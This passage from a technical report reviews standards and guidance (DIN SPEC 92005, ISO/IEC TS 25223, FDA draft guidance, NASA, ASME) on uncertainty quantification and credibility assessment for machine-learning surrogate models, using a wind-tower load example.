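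DIN's *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), also known as DIN SPEC 92005, goes further into the subject. The German standards body gives requirements and recommendations on twelve topics, including calibration, overconfidence and statistical confidence. An informative annex describes common calibration metrics for both classes and continuous quantities, as examples rather than requirements. The table of contents lists the detection of unfamiliar inputs as an application, but no section on acceptance thresholds or on testing calibration under distribution shift. The worked examples are a drone finding its landing pad and a system recognising traffic signs.

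DIN SPEC 92005 is the forerunner of an international document, ISO/IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* (2024), planned as TS 25223. ISO and IEC registered the project on 6 August 2024, and its record shows no later stage. A joint ISO/IEC working group on functional safety and AI systems is responsible for the document.

The proposal, which the British standards body BSI published for comment, follows the structure of the German document almost clause by clause. It argues that existing AI standards do not cover uncertainty quantification in detail, and it mentions a need for "objectively verifiable criteria" but proposes none. A separate ISO/IEC draft on verifying and validating AI systems, TS 42119-3, includes ways to measure calibration error, but these do not determine how much error is acceptable.

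The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the most detailed list of evidence in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which covers models that support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The document takes its main concepts from ASME V&V 40, the standard for models of medical devices, and sets out seven steps, from defining the question to deciding whether the model is adequate.

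The level of evidence required depends on the model's risk, which combines the consequence of a wrong decision with the model's influence on that decision. For example, a manufacturer might use a model to check how much of a drug each vial contains. A wrong volume would have serious consequences, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, so the model has little influence and the risk is medium.

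The FDA asks developers to explain how they estimated the uncertainty of the model's predictions, and suggests repeatability studies as one way to do it. It also asks for a confidence interval for every performance figure, but that measures a different kind of uncertainty. If a model detects 90% of defective vials, with a confidence interval from 85% to 94%, the interval describes how precisely the test measured the detection rate, not how uncertain the model is about a particular vial.

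The draft lists many performance metrics, such as sensitivity and the share of positive results that are correct, but none of them measures whether the stated uncertainties are right. It calls for stricter acceptance criteria for higher-risk models but gives no numbers. It notes that a model may perform worse if the conditions of use differ from the development data, and it asks developers to explain how well the test data match the use. It doesn't specify a particular test under those different conditions.

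| Text | Status | Score for the uncertainty estimate | Threshold | Test under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's standard and handbook | In use | No required score | Each project sets its own | Validation should include abnormal and off-design conditions |
| ASME VVUQ 70 | In development | None in Kaizer's outline | None in Kaizer's outline | None in Kaizer's outline |
| DIN SPEC 92005 | Published in 2024 | Examples in an annex | None in its contents | None in its contents |
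| ISO/IEC TS 25223 | Registered in 2024 | None in the proposal | None in the proposal | None in the proposal |
| FDA guidance | Draft from 2025 | No required score | Stricter at higher risk, without numbers | Developer explains how the test data fit the use |

The FDA guidance is still a draft, according to the agency's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. Two newer texts, both from January 2026, address some of the same topics. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten guiding principles for AI in drug development, and the international body that harmonises drug regulation adopted M15, a guideline on using models in drug development. According to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), a law firm's summary, M15 covers machine-learning models, and developers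 are expected to describe the limitations of their training data.

### Should there be a universal threshold?

The lack of numbers is mostly deliberate. Suppose the surrogate predicts a load of 100 meganewton-metres with a stated standard deviation of 5, when it should be 8. If the tower can withstand 150, the error hardly matters because an overload is practically impossible either way. If the tower can withstand only 120, the stated chance of an overload is about 1 in 30,000, but the real chance is about 1 in 160. A universal limit on the error in the uncertainty estimate would therefore be too strict for the first tower or too lax for the second.

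NASA's handbook also says, in general terms, that the uncertainty in a result may not matter for one decision but may make the best estimate questionable for another. ASME states that V&V 40 is not meant as a quantitative method for establishing credibility, and leaves the assessment to engineering judgement. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* likewise offers its recommendations as guidance rather than a rigid checklist.

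But if every project chooses its own tests, nobody can compare the results. One team might check its intervals on 20 simulations and report the ECE, another might use 1,825 simulations and report the CRPS, and both could say they had quantified and validated the uncertainty. A decision maker who sees the same level on both credibility assessments cannot tell that one team used a test that a bad interval passes a fifth of the time.

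Kaizer points out another weakness of relying on judgement. Most current credibility frameworks depend heavily on experience and expert opinion, which may fail to reveal a kind of error that nobody has seen before.

These two positions can be reconciled, because a standard can specify what teams must test and report while letting each project decide what result it needs. It could require every team to report a proper score, coverage and width for each important group of conditions, the number of independent cases, and the results of at least one test on shifted inputs. The two teams above would then have to disclose how many cases they used, 20 and 1,825, and a reviewer could see the difference.

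The shift test would be the hardest part to standardise. Researchers can blur every photograph by the same amount, but no equivalent of blur suits towers, wings and crystals alike. A standard might instead require each team to train and calibrate without the most extreme part of its data, such as all waves above 5 metres, and then report coverage on that part. This would not test 10-metre waves, but two teams that model towers could compare their results.

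### Added conditions for learned models

Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors*, conclude that the usual credibility assessment for computer models in medicine also works for machine learning, but that the result holds only for the test sets the team used. Nobody can be certain that a learned model's inputs are necessary and sufficient for predicting the quantity of interest.

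A related consensus statement sets out the procedure. It comes from a community of 747 experts, of whom 35 took part and supported the result. Aldieri, Babarenda Gamage and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of ML predictors*, describe seven steps:

1. Define the use and the largest error that would still leave the prediction useful for it.
2. Choose a source of true values, with measurements at least ten times more accurate than that error.
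3. Measure the prediction error at a sample of conditions.
4. Identify the possible sources of the error.
5. Work out how much each source contributes.
6. Check that each contribution has the distribution one would expect.
7. Look for biases that could appear in routine use but not in the controlled tests.

The threshold in the first step is based on how the surrogate will be used, which is consistent with NASA and the FDA. But the threshold limits the error of the prediction, and no step limits the error of a stated interval. A surrogate could satisfy the first step without reporting any uncertainty.

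Aldieri and colleagues require the error to stay below the threshold at every point tested. They regard this as stricter than a reliability assessment, which estimates how often a prediction will be unacceptably wrong. The criterion becomes harder to meet as the number of tests grows. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 meganewton-metres, and the threshold is 15, a surrogate has about a 95% chance of passing 20 independent tests but less than a 1% chance of passing 1,825. Unless the number of tests is fixed, a team can improve its chance of passing by running fewer.

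Aldieri and colleagues see the seventh step as the main difference between learned models and models built from scientific laws. If the laws are right, they determine which inputs matter. A learned model's inputs are whatever predicted well in the training data. They may include quantities with no real influence and leave out one that matters but was "silent", meaning it hardly varied in that data. For example, if every load measurement came from newly installed platforms, marine growth would be silent. A network trained on those measurements could pass every test on new platforms and then underestimate the load on old ones.

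How much this difficulty affects a surrogate depends on where its data come from. If the surrogate copies a simulation, the engineers know exactly which inputs the simulation uses and can vary all of them, so the difficulty is much smaller than for a medical model that learns from patient records. It returns if the engineers kept a quantity such as the drag coefficient fixed in every run, or if the simulation leaves out something that matters.

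Aldieri and colleagues suggest approving the model only for cases like those in its test sets, and widening the approved use as more varied test data become available. Viceconti and colleagues also call for periodic retesting once the model is in use. An operator could do this for the tower by fitting strain gauges and comparing the measured loads with the surrogate's intervals every year. The comparison would come too late to change the design, but the operator could still reduce the turbine's power in high waves if the intervals proved too narrow.

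The other remedy is a safety layer that checks more quantities than the model uses. If the model uses five of 20 quantities, the team still records all 20 for every training and test case. When a new case looks unlike the earlier ones in any of the 20, the system withholds its prediction or adds a warning. For the tower, the team could record the thickness of marine growth even though the surrogate doesn't use it, which would catch a change that a check on wind and waves would miss. Aldieri and colleagues acknowledge the cost of collecting the extra data. The team also has to think of marine growth beforehand, since a safety layer can only check quantities the team has chosen to measure.
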